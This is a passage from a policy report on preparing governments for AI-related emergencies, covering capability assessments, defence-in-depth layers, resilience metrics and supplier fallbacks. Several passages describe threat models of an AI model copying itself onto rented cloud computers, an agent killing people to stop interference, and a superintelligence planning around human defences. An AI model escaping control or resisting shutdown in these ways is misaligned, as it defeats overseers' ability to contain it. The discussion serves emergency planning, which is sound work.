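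Britain has a similar exercise, the National Capabilities Assessment. The Cabinet Office reports that the 2026 edition tested 23 response capabilities against the reasonable worst cases in the government's planning assumptions. For the first time, a dedicated team also challenged the findings, a practice known as red-teaming. A parallel assessment of local responders has covered subjects including evacuation and shelter, cyberattacks, telecoms and disruption to the water supply.

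The national assessment is internal, and the Cabinet Office says only that the government is addressing "systemic findings", so outsiders cannot tell which of the 23 are weak. The assessment also depends on which worst cases officials wrote. A good result for water supply would be reassuring about the water scenario, but the public register has no worst case for loss of control. Even an excellent result would therefore probably not show whether anyone could get a foreign cloud company to act within a day.

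The British government is reviewing the method behind its national risk assessment, partly so that it can consider several scenarios for each risk, and plans to start applying the lessons in 2027. This would bring its practice closer to testing against many futures.

### A pilot for AI

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on AI with the library of scenarios described earlier. They wrote each response capability as an action on a target, such as containing the deployment of a model, and listed 65 of them. They judged each one by three yes-or-no tests, which they call gates:

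- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for it?
- *Deployable*: could a competent government use it in time without preparing for it specifically?
- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it, or without other measures that depend on it?

They then gave two scores from 1 to 3. *Effectiveness* ranges from no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. *Externalities* are the harm that the measure itself does, ranging from money and effort alone to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who had little to fear from the original danger. Each scenario also has a severity, which can be national, global catastrophic or existential.

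The raters followed each scenario to the first moment when the government would need the response capability, know that it should act, and be able to act. In the loss-of-control scenario, the government first needs to cut off the model's computers on day 1, but officials hear about the copy only on day 6. Raters would therefore score the measure as of day 6, when the model runs on about 32 computers instead of 10. This rule is sensible because it is easy to overrate a measure that would have worked if someone had known to act.

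A government can then choose a rule for setting priorities. Each rule counts the scenarios in which a response capability meets certain conditions.

| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of at most 2 |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness of 3, externalities of at most 2 |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 1 |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 |
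| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, in existential scenarios only |

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 response capabilities, each at most twice. They call the results illustrative and treat the ranking as tentative. A full assessment would cover 1,820 combinations of response capability and scenario, with five ratings for each.

Under most rules, the two leading response capabilities were mobilising the government's own institutions and taking joint action with other countries, because coordination helps in almost every crisis. Coordination rarely ends a crisis, however, and under the decisive-only rule mobilising institutions met the conditions in only 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing a model's deployment is seldom needed but can stop a crisis completely, and it rose to 32 per cent under that rule, the highest score.

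Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking stays much the same under most rules, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on how much risk to accept. That is attractive, but some of the agreement between the rules comes from how they wrote them. Four of the five require an effectiveness of at least 2, so an option that is moderately useful everywhere will tend to do well under all four. They also recommend naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and checking which contacts the government already has at AI companies and among its allies. This advice is reasonable anyway because following it would cost little.

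Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 response capabilities at once, so Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them may in effect have nothing. This is true of some gaps but not others. If nobody can reach one of three cloud companies running copies of the model, the copies there keep doubling and the work at the other two is largely wasted. If the ambulance service cannot go back to paper, patients suffer, but the model does not spread any further as a result. The count of 12 is also probably too high, because the test for necessity includes anything that another necessary measure depends on, so a chain of three measures can count as three separate needs.

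Biological and cyber scenarios drew more on what governments already have, such as health agencies and computer emergency teams. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was 38 per cent for biological scenarios and 36 per cent for cyber ones, compared with 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. These figures are for a hypothetical competent government, and a real one might do much better or worse. For instance, a country that hosts the data centres can shut down cloud services more easily, although legal powers also matter.

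Four of the 13 response capabilities were needed only in the existential scenarios: containment of computing power, of models, of their deployment and of infrastructure. A government preparing for the extreme cases could start with these four. But only seven scenarios were existential, and some of the 52 unrated response capabilities might matter just as much.

In one scenario about a race to build artificial general intelligence, none of the 13 items on the list was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either the list is missing something or the problem is not an emergency. The second explanation fits the gradual forms of harm.

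The researchers rated the response capabilities themselves, which is a serious weakness. They had also chosen the scenarios and written the criteria, so the ratings reflect one small team's assumptions about events that no government has faced. They had a language model score the same written assessments, but say that such ratings need checking against human experts before use. A panel of emergency managers, cloud engineers and public health officials would be a much better test, especially if some of them had no part in designing the method.

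### Two rules, two rankings

A smaller grid shows how the result depends on the choice of rule and scenarios. The ratings are illustrative, and each cell lists effectiveness first and externalities second. The last two columns count the scenarios that meet each rule's conditions. The third scenario is a pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI, and the fourth is a power cut after a faulty update to the AI system that runs the electricity grid.

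| Response capability | Water scenario | Loss-of-control scenario | AI-designed pandemic | AI power cut | No-regret | Decisive-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring together the companies and agencies involved | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Run essential services by hand | 3, 1 | 2, 1 | Not applicable | 3, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cut off the AI system | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 |

Under the no-regret rule, a government would improve coordination first, then manual operation, then its ability to cut off AI systems. Under the decisive-only rule, manual operation comes first and coordination last. Cutting off the AI system does not help in the water scenario because the criminals have already done the damage by the time anyone closes their account.

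Neither rule includes cost. Coordination is cheap enough to come first under either rule, so the decisive-only column is more useful for choosing between the two expensive options, training crews to run services by hand and building a way to cut off an AI system.

The mix of scenarios implicitly weights the results here too. Suppose the planner replaces the pandemic and the power cut with two more loss-of-control scenarios that have the same ratings as the one in the table. Cutting off the AI system would then be decisive in three scenarios and manual operation in only one, so the ranking would reverse without any change in the ratings. Mengesha and colleagues warn that explicit weights would bring back the guesses about likelihood that the method is meant to avoid. A planner can at least repeat the count with different sets of scenarios and see which priorities hold.

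A single rating can matter as much as the choice of scenarios. The rating of 2 for externalities in the loss-of-control scenario depends on cloud companies being able to identify the right computers. On day 10 the second company could not, so it switched off a whole data centre that nine hospitals relied on. The model posed little threat to their patients, so on the pilot's scale that shutdown would score 3 and fail under both rules. Before relying on a shutdown, a government would need to check that cloud companies can find the copies of the model without cutting off other customers.

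## Dividing effort between prevention, response and resilience

Ranking response capabilities helps a government spend its emergency budget well, but ministers must also decide how large that budget should be. They could instead spend the money for tankers and trained crews on catching criminals before they attack, or on inspecting AI developers. Researchers who study human extinction have worked out a simple way to compare such options.

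### Three layers of defence

For a catastrophe to kill everyone, it must start, grow to a global scale despite efforts to stop it, and then either kill the survivors or keep them from recovering. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) calls the defences at these stages *prevention*, *response* and *resilience*. If terrorists made a deadly virus, police might catch them before they released it, health agencies might contain the outbreak, and people in remote places might survive a worldwide pandemic. *Defence in depth* means using several layers of protection, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

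Emergency managers use "response" and "resilience" differently from this model. Response in the model includes work done years ahead, such as stockpiling vaccines, which emergency managers would call preparedness. Resilience covers only humanity's ability to survive and recover from a global catastrophe, whereas in the usual sense a town is resilient if its clinic stays open through a flood.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1 chance of starting, a 0.2 chance of becoming global if it starts, and a 0.5 chance of causing extinction if it becomes global. The chance of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. The table shows how improving only one layer changes that figure.

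| Layer | Chance that it fails | Extinction risk if that chance halves | Extinction risk if that chance falls by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 0.1 | 0.5 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Response | 0.2 | 0.5 per cent | 0.75 per cent |
| Resilience | 0.5 | 0.5 per cent | 0.9 per cent |

Halving any of the three chances halves the total risk, but the effect of cutting a chance by a given number of percentage points depends on which one is cut. Planners should therefore find out which chance is cheapest to halve. Suppose the first halving costs £1 billion for response, £2 billion for resilience and £4 billion for prevention, and a second halving for response costs £3 billion because the easy improvements have been made. A government with £1 billion should spend it all on response. With £10 billion it can afford all four halvings, which cut the risk from 1 per cent to about 0.06 per cent.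 Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large budget should usually be divided among all three layers, but that a small one may be better spent on fewer.

Some layers of defence are not worth funding for certain risks. A large asteroid impact would cause worldwide damage almost at once, so the chance of the damage becoming global is close to 1 and very hard to reduce. Governments would do more good by spending on finding and deflecting asteroids, and on ways to feed people afterwards, than on trying to contain the damage.

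The model measures only the risk of extinction, so it overstates the value of resilience for most governments. In the example, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe and a 2 per cent chance of a global one. Halving the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone changes neither figure, whereas halving the chance that a catastrophe starts halves both. A government that also wants to avoid disasters that people survive should put more into prevention and response than it would if it cared only about extinction.

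### When one cause defeats every layer

Multiplying the failure rates gives a small total risk only if the layers fail for different reasons. If the example also includes a 5 per cent chance that a single cause defeats all three layers, the total risk becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6 per cent. Most of the earlier advice then no longer applies. Halving the failure rate of one layer lowers the total only to about 5.5 per cent, but halving the chance of the common cause lowers it to about 3.5 per cent.

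The formula still holds because it uses conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. With the common cause included, the chance that a catastrophe becomes global once it has started rises from 20 to 48 per cent, and the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction rises from 50 to 86 per cent. Planners who estimate these chances from ordinary disasters will badly underestimate them, because the catastrophes that get past prevention are disproportionately the ones that also get past response and resilience.

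In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether the techniques that developers use, or propose to use, to make AI systems behave as intended would fail together. If ten techniques each failed one time in ten, and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If they always failed together, the chance would be one in ten, and nine of them would add no protection. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in what AI can do, or developers' refusal to make the sacrifices that safety requires. They tentatively found that many of the conditions affected several techniques. Their analysis is theoretical, so it cannot show how often the techniques would fail together in practice.

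AI could be a common cause of failure in a way that a flood cannot, because organisations in every layer may use it. If the developer in the loss-of-control scenario used its new model to check security logs, the cloud companies used it to spot suspicious customers, and the ambulance service used it to sort calls, a fault in the model could hide the escape, delay the search and disrupt the ambulances. A bad update would be enough to cause this, even if the model were not hostile.

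A hostile system would be worse, because it could look for such connections and exploit them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term *agency risk* for a threat that deliberately tries to reach everyone and can anticipate how people plan to survive. One of their examples is an AI agent that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its aims. Nobody foresees the threat, and the agent becomes dangerous in one large step, which leaves few chances to respond.

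Planners can reduce the danger of layers failing together by listing what the layers share, such as suppliers, power, data centres, AI models and key staff. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a plan for a power cut that is stored on a computer. Planners can also add a layer that fails for different reasons, even if it is not very good. A tired human inspector who catches half of the problems an AI monitor misses halves the risk, while a second AI monitor that misses all the same problems adds nothing.

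Layers can also interfere with one another, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves this out. In their example, travel restrictions slow a pandemic but also slow research on a treatment. Similarly, the data-centre shutdown in the loss-of-control scenario helps contain the AI model but disrupts hospitals.

### From hazards to vulnerabilities

The layers model starts with a catastrophe and the barriers against it. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) argued that extinction researchers were putting too much effort into hazards and too little into vulnerability and exposure. Its concern was the kind of slow weakening that Kasirzadeh describes, which historians have found in the collapse of past civilisations. Such a "boring apocalypse" might be more likely than a spectacular one, and work on single hazards would do little to prevent it.

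They sort vulnerabilities by how people become vulnerable. The water scenario has an example of nearly every kind, and the last row adds one.

| Kind | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Being human | People need water every day |
| Passive | Nobody has built a defence | The company has no crews who can run all the works by hand |
| Active | People's own careless arrangements | One contractor maintains the software at five places |
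| Intentional | Someone keeps it on purpose | An intelligence agency hides a flaw in the control software so that it can use it abroad |

Law becomes more useful further down the table. It cannot remove people's need for water, but it can require water companies to train crews, limit how many companies rely on one contractor, and make agencies disclose dangerous flaws.

Many of the active vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues list are also common causes. They include security flaws in computer chips used worldwide, centralised electricity grids and heavy reliance on a few staple crops, each of which could weaken several layers at once. Reducing vulnerability may therefore be the best way to make the layers independent.

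An event elsewhere can remove a defence without anyone noticing. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. The airport was crowded with planes diverted after a terrorist attack at another airport, so pilots had to taxi along the runway instead of a separate route. Neither event alone would have killed so many people.

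The approach's weakness is its breadth. Liu and colleagues count distrust of government, bureaucratic self-interest and population growth among the vulnerabilities, which gives a minister no obvious place to begin. Multiplying hazard, vulnerability and exposure doesn't help either, because most of them have no units of measurement. The method works best for finding weaknesses within a scenario that planners have already chosen.

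### Where AI policy puts its effort

In AI, most of the effort goes into prevention. Frontier developers' safety policies set out tests, conditions for release and limits on use, and Mengesha argues that they rest on the assumption that these measures will work. He does not count policies or spending, so his argument and diagram show the direction of the imbalance but not its size. Mengesha and colleagues similarly criticize governments for basing prevention policies on a few specific threats and assuming that officials will identify a new danger and choose a strategy before it does any harm.

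Even very good prevention leaves a lot of risk when there are many attempts. If safeguards block 99 per cent of serious attempts to misuse AI, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. Mengesha thinks people outside AI companies also need to be ready to act together when an attempt succeeds.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* gives some support for this view at the national level. It assesses 24 countries and finds that they need better emergency coordination and better reviews after incidents. China is a partial exception. Its February 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But the list covers areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", and the paper says much of the technical work of carrying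 out an emergency response remains to be done.

Money is one reason for the imbalance. Everyone benefits a little from a society that copes well with AI accidents, but the few organisations that slow down or pay for spare capacity bear the cost, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Prevention has a similar but weaker problem, because a developer that prevents an accident also avoids being sued over it.

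### Resilience as a national advantage

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), gives governments a self-interested reason to pay for resilience. It starts with the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident". In a complicated system whose parts affect one another quickly, small failures combine in ways the designers never imagined, and adding safety devices cannot rule this out. Companies are now connecting AI agents, which act without waiting for a person, to such systems, so Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become a regular part of life.

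American debates about AI strategy often focus on the race to build artificial general intelligence first, but Jackson cites earlier work that describes five races, including those to adopt AI across the economy and to use it for military power. He argues that the first country to get advanced AI wins only a head start. After that, its position depends on its *net benefit*, the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and unrest. In his example, a country that gets the technology later but has 5 per cent lower costs eventually overtakes the leader.

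How soon it does so depends heavily on the cost of the accidents. In the illustrative table below, AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, the leader starts five years earlier, and the follower's costs are 5 per cent lower.

| Leader's yearly costs | Leader's yearly net benefit | Follower's yearly net benefit | Years for the follower to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 11 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 100 |
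| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 900 |

If costs exceed benefits, the leader loses money every year and the follower may be ahead from the day it starts. But if accidents continue to cost little, a small advantage in resilience is worth almost nothing in this race, and the follower also has to pay for the measures that gave it the advantage. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in the favourable futures. His argument is best read as a case for insurance, since nobody knows yet which row of the table applies.

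He also found that American and Chinese national strategies mention AI risks but don't treat managing them as a source of strength. An economic argument for resilience may persuade ministers who are tired of hearing about safety. Resilience measures also work before anyone has established whether criminals, a foreign state or a faulty AI agent caused the damage.

### Is resilience worth funding?

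Jackson sets aside the futures in which AI kills everyone, but says that this is not a reason to ignore them. Those futures are the main issue for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost every mental task) would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with methods like today's. If they are right, response and resilience would almost certainly fail, because a superintelligence could find people's food stores and hand-operated pumps and plan around them. The chance of extinction would then be roughly the chance that someone builds the system.

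Supporters of resilience mostly concede this point. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' rule implies that a layer should get no funding if it will almost certainly fail and money cannot improve it. Liu and colleagues accept that vulnerability hardly matters for the most extreme hazards, and Mengesha says that calculations about existential risk still favor prevention.

A comparison of expected deaths also strongly supports prevention. Suppose that Britain faces a 2 per cent chance of a hostile superintelligence that would kill all of its roughly 70 million people, and a 20 per cent chance of an attack on water that would kill 200. The expected tolls are 1.4 million and 40. Even if the superintelligence were a thousand times less likely, its expected toll would be 35 times that of the water attack.

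Those figures don't settle the matter, because the same money can't usually pay for either kind of protection. Cutting crew training at a water company would not make a foreign AI developer more careful. The two kinds of work also need different people, since someone who can run a treatment works by hand is seldom qualified to inspect an AI model. They compete mainly for ministers' time and for legislation, and the objection is strongest there. A government that can pass only one AI law this year should probably not use it on resilience measures such as backup pumps.

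Another reply is that a dangerous system might be beatable at first. Jackson notes that the less extreme futures could be steps on the way to the worst, with early chances to put useful measures in place. A model that still needs stolen money and rented computers is easier to stop if banks and cloud companies have good defences. This reply depends on AI improving gradually. If one system became vastly more capable within days, nobody would have time to put those measures in place.

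Another worry is that resilience shifts responsibility away from developers. If hospitals and water companies can cope with AI failures, politicians may feel less pressure to prevent them, leaving the public to bear risks that companies chose to take. Flood planners face a similar problem when people build on low ground because a levee protects it. In his paper, Jackson sensibly advises people to keep a separate bank account in case an AI agent empties the main one, but this leaves customers protecting themselves from someone else's product. He also says he leaves out how costs and benefits fall on different groups within a country, so a large net benefit in his scenarios could go to shareholders while accidents harm other people.

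Governments can address much of the worry about who pays by making developers contribute. Jackson suggests clear rules on liability and insurance. Mengesha proposes that companies post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when one of their declared triggers was met. Neither works perfectly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that the threat of blame encourages prevention but also gives people a reason to hide mistakes, which is especially dangerous with AI because responders need to hear about them early.

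Prevention can also make people complacent. Liu and colleagues fear that politicians will adopt a simple technical fix as a symbolic gesture and neglect harder reforms. A government that has funded AI safety research may feel that it has dealt with the problem, although the research does not protect a town whose water supply depends on one contractor.

Which side is right depends on the scenario:

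- *The water scenario.* Resilience deserves most of the extra money. There are many possible attackers, some could use models that no developer controls, and the same tankers and crews would help after a flood.
- *The AI-designed pandemic.* All three layers matter. Limits on dangerous models and materials can stop some attacks, and the response to a natural outbreak would work against many of the rest. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) recommends resilience for dangers that rules on models cannot catch, as when someone combines a model with sensitive biological data.
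- *The loss-of-control scenario.* The developer's prevention and the cloud companies' response matter most. Paper procedures at the ambulance service protect patients from the side effects, and the developer should pay for them.
- *A hostile superintelligence.* Yudkowsky and Soares are right that only prevention is worth much, and a government that thinks this likely should spend its political effort on stopping anyone from building one.
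- *A gradual loss of human influence.* An emergency budget is of little use here, and the work falls to the people who write tax, labour and election law.

Officials face the hardest decisions when they do not know whether an incident can be contained. In the loss-of-control scenario, a copy of the AI running on 20 rented computers on day 4 could be a nuisance that engineers will clear up within two weeks, or it could grow until nobody can stop it. Early detection keeps the damage small in the first case, and in the second it may give responders their only chance to stop it.

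## Building resilience to AI-related shocks

People still need water, food and medical care while engineers try to contain an AI incident. Resilience generally means a society's ability to keep providing these things. Researchers use the word in three senses, and each would lead a government to spend differently.

- *Return* means getting back to the old state quickly. The company in the water scenario would rebuild its control systems from clean copies and run all three works exactly as before.
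- *Persistence* means keeping the essential functions going even if much else changes. The company would run the works by hand, and tankers would supply whoever was still without water.
- *Transformation* means replacing an arrangement that no longer works. The region's water companies would stop depending on one contractor.

In 1973, the ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished a system's resilience, meaning its ability to persist through shocks, from its stability. In the forests of eastern Canada, an insect called the spruce budworm kills large numbers of balsam firs every few decades. These outbreaks make the forest unstable, but they also help preserve its mix of trees, because the firs would otherwise crowd out the spruce and birch. A system can also be stable without being resilient. A hospital that hands its appointments, staffing and drug orders to one AI system may run more smoothly,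 but if that system fails, the staff may no longer know how to do the work themselves.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) points out a tension between coping with a shock, which preserves a system as it is, and transforming the system. For example, a water company that restores service within two weeks may see no reason to change its contractor.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Resisting a shock includes making it less likely, so the definition overlaps with prevention. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) worry that "resilience" is becoming a buzzword. Technology companies have used the word in promotional material and in arguments against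 regulation. Anyone who calls for resilience should therefore name the service to protect, the shock to protect it from and who will pay.

### Measuring the loss

Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a way to measure resilience to earthquakes in 2003. They plot the quality of a service over time, from 0 to 100 per cent of normal, and take the area between full service and actual service as the loss:

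loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt

Q(t) is the percentage of normal service at time t, and the integral runs from the start of the shock until service is back to normal. The unit is the percentage-point day, so a service that runs at 90 per cent of normal for one day loses 10 percentage-point days.

In a simplified version of the water scenario, supply falls to 40 per cent of normal and recovers evenly over ten days. The loss is the area of a triangle 60 points high and ten days long, which is ½ × 60 × 10, or 300 percentage-point days. If better preparation means that supply falls only to 70 per cent of normal and recovers in five days, the depth and length of the outage are both halved, and the loss drops to a quarter of that, ½ × 30 × 5, or 75.

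In the full scenario, only 200,000 of the company's 800,000 customers have water on days 2 to 5, a loss of 75 points a day for four days. Half of the customers have water on days 6 to 11, a loss of 50 points a day for six days. The total loss is 600 points. If trained crews had run two of the three works by hand from day 2, service would have stayed at 75 per cent for those ten days and the loss would have been 250 points.

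Bruneau and colleagues name four properties planners can look for that limit how much function a system loses in a shock and for how long. *Robustness* is the strength to withstand the shock, as when intruders cannot cross a control network. *Redundancy* is having a substitute, such as a spare pump. *Resourcefulness* is the ability to spot problems and find people and money to fix them, and *rapidity* is doing so in time.

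The measure has a serious flaw for planning, because very different outages can have the same area. A loss of 600 could mean that nobody has water for six days, which would kill people, or that supply runs 10 per cent low for two months, which would mostly inconvenience gardeners. The measure also gives a hospital's water the same weight as everyone else's. A planner should therefore also set a minimum for each essential user, such as 10 litres per person per day and an uninterrupted supply to hospitals. The choice of what to count also matters. The figures above count only working taps, so they leave out water delivered by tankers, which keeps people alive.

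### Measuring capacity before a shock

Bruneau's curve can only be drawn from a real or simulated outage. To assess a country beforehand, Gandhi and colleagues use indicators of vulnerability, *coping capacity* (the resources to absorb a shock and recover immediately afterwards) and *adaptive capacity* (the longer-term policies that reduce the risk or the damage). The table lists some of the indicators they suggest.

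| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Hospital beds per person; population density; presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Number of security professionals; how quickly organisations install software repairs | Medical stockpiles; training for first responders |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards for infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term health planning |

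A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, showed that it is useful but hard to apply. Only 15 per cent of Australian government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024, yet an international index placed the country in its top tier for cybersecurity. A planner who looked only at the index would have missed the weakness. The trial also found that Australia did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and that only two of six hospitals in a Queensland survey had held chemical or biological training in the past year.

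Gandhi and colleagues did not give Australia an overall score because they had no ideal level or other countries to compare it with. Some of the evidence was also thin. For example, the assessment of Australia's health plan for chemical, biological and nuclear incidents includes a B-minus grade from the AI model Claude.

Indicators can mislead even when the data are good. Much of the Australian health data came from the Global Health Security Index, which in 2019 ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then had very high death rates in the first year of COVID-19. Later research that adjusted for population age and unreported deaths found that countries with higher scores did tend to do better, so the index is probably useful as a rough guide, though it could not show whether leaders would use the capacity they had.

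The framework can also apply to smaller units, such as regions. In the water scenario, the regional government could track how many treatment works have staff who ran them by hand in the past year, how many hours the stored water would last, and how many tankers could arrive within a day. It could also track how many water companies use the same contractor. These figures are cheaper to collect than a national index, and each points to something officials can fix.

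Simons and colleagues adapt the framework to companies that supply AI agents and test it on Microsoft's public documents. A company increases vulnerability when hospitals and utilities depend on its product. It can increase coping capacity by giving customers tools that detect failures quickly, and adaptive capacity by advising them to keep people in charge of important steps. Because public documents show only what a company promises, regulators would still need to check what its customers do.

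### Avoiding, defending and remedying

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish measures that change what AI can do, or who can get it, from *adaptation*, which reduces the harm from a given AI capability once people have it. They argue that limiting capabilities and access will get harder as costs fall. Training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, used at least $4.6 million of computing, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

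They describe harm from AI as a chain. A developer builds a capability, other people obtain it, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation can interrupt the last three steps:

- *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use less likely, by making it harder or by making punishment more certain.
- *Defence* reduces the chance that a dangerous use causes the initial harm, or the size of that harm.
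- *Remedy* limits the damage that follows.

In the water scenario, the criminals' break-in is the use, the shutdown of the works is the initial harm, and the effect on 600,000 people without water is the damage. Police who catch ransom gangs contribute to avoidance. A network that keeps the contractor's computers away from the pumps is a defence, and water tankers are a remedy. Laying out the chain helps a planner see when all the money is going to one step.

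Bernardi and colleagues also apply the scheme to loss of control, by which they mean a gradual handover of important decisions to AI. Their suggestions include limits on automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved reliable, protection for whistleblowers, and agencies that could remove a harmful AI decision-maker from a company, much as competition authorities break up monopolies. These ideas suit the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but they would help much less if a model suddenly copied itself.

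Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a continuous cycle in which people identify a risk, assess possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure whether they worked. They define resilience as the capacity to sustain this cycle. Society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after researchers understood them, and it will have much less time to respond to the risks of AI.

### The head start

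New AI capabilities usually appear first in a few companies' best models. Later they reach *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run privately and strip of safeguards. Defenders can use the time in between to prepare.

The lag between the release of closed models and of open-weight models that match them is short and seems to be shrinking. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) discusses figures from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that on cyber tasks, leading open-weight models now match closed models released four to seven months earlier. In evaluations between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Across all kinds of capability, estimates range from about three to twelve months.

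Suppose that on 1 January a developer gives the water companies' contractor early access to a model that can find flaws in control software, and that open-weight models will match it between the start of May and the start of August. The contractor needs one month to find the flaws and two to write and test repairs, so the repairs are ready on 1 April. The water companies install updates only when they shut a works down for maintenance, twice a year, so the last works may not get its repair until 1 October, leaving it exposed for two to five months. If each company agrees to an extra shutdown within a month of the repairs being ready, every works has its repair by 1 May. A government could achieve this by paying for the extra shutdowns, without the contractor's engineers having to work faster.

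The lag between releases is only a rough guide to the time available. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes this lag from the time a particular attacker needs to get a good enough substitute by any route, and from the time defenders need to put protection in place. The criminals in the water scenario used a commercial model through an ordinary account, so they did not have to wait for an open-weight one. A less skilled group might need months to turn a downloaded model into a working attack.

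Defenders can also use open models. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), open release can allow faster local defences and reduce dependence on central infrastructure, but it lowers overall risk only if these defences spread faster than attackers gain from the models. For instance, an ambulance service could keep an open-weight model on its own computers in case its usual supplier suspended service. Under this framework, the same model could be acceptable in a well-prepared country and too dangerous in a poorly prepared one. This is hard to apply because a developer cannot release a model in only one country.

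*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the present as a narrow window for societies to prepare while threats remain comparatively limited. That window may already be closing for cyberattacks, since new AI models have helped people find more than ten times as many flaws in some critical software during the past year. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually, to give defenders more time. The extra time is useful only if someone has planned what to do with it.

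### Fallbacks and spare suppliers

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, though unrelated to AI, was the best recent test of dependence on shared software. The company withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, banks, broadcasters and hospitals.

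Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, one at a time, and CrowdStrike needed ten days to get about 99 per cent of them back online. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. Gandhi and colleagues put Australian losses above A$1 billion, citing a press estimate from three days after the outage.

Organisations with the same problem recovered at very different speeds. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up, while other large American airlines were mostly back to normal sooner. In England, many family doctors lost access to their patients' records and went back to paper notes and handwritten prescriptions, which slowed care but allowed it to continue.

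Paper backups work only if there are enough staff who know how to use them. As an illustration, if an ambulance dispatcher handles 20 calls an hour with AI and 12 without it, a service with ten dispatchers would need 17 to answer the same 200 calls an hour. Any service can measure its own figures by switching the system off for an hour on a quiet day. The fallback also has to cover every step of the job. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this case to show how weakness in one service can undo resilience in another.

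A second supplier protects against a different failure, one that affects every site a single supplier serves. China escaped most of the CrowdStrike outage because few organisations there used the product. To illustrate the effect of using different suppliers, suppose that each contractor has a 5 per cent chance each year of a failure that shuts down every site it maintains, and that these failures are independent.

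| | One contractor for all three works | A different contractor for each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one works in a year | 5 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Chance of losing all three | 5 per cent | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Average number of people affected per year | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Splitting the work among three contractors leaves the average loss of service unchanged and makes outages more common. It is still the better arrangement, because the region's 20 tankers can supply the 200,000 people affected when one works fails, but the region could not cope with losing all three. The benefit disappears if the contractors all depend on the same thing, such as one cloud company or AI model.

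The same reasoning appears in advice on AI more generally. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes a guide for policymakers that recommends reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the capacity to adapt. Using several contractors limits the spread of harm whether a criminal, a careless engineer or an AI agent causes it.

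### Faster software repair

AI can also help find and fix the software flaws that attackers exploit. In 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep reportedly found a flaw in time to stop attackers from using it. In August that year, AI systems in the final of a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. DARPA is also funding work to translate old code automatically into a programming language that prevents a common class of errors.

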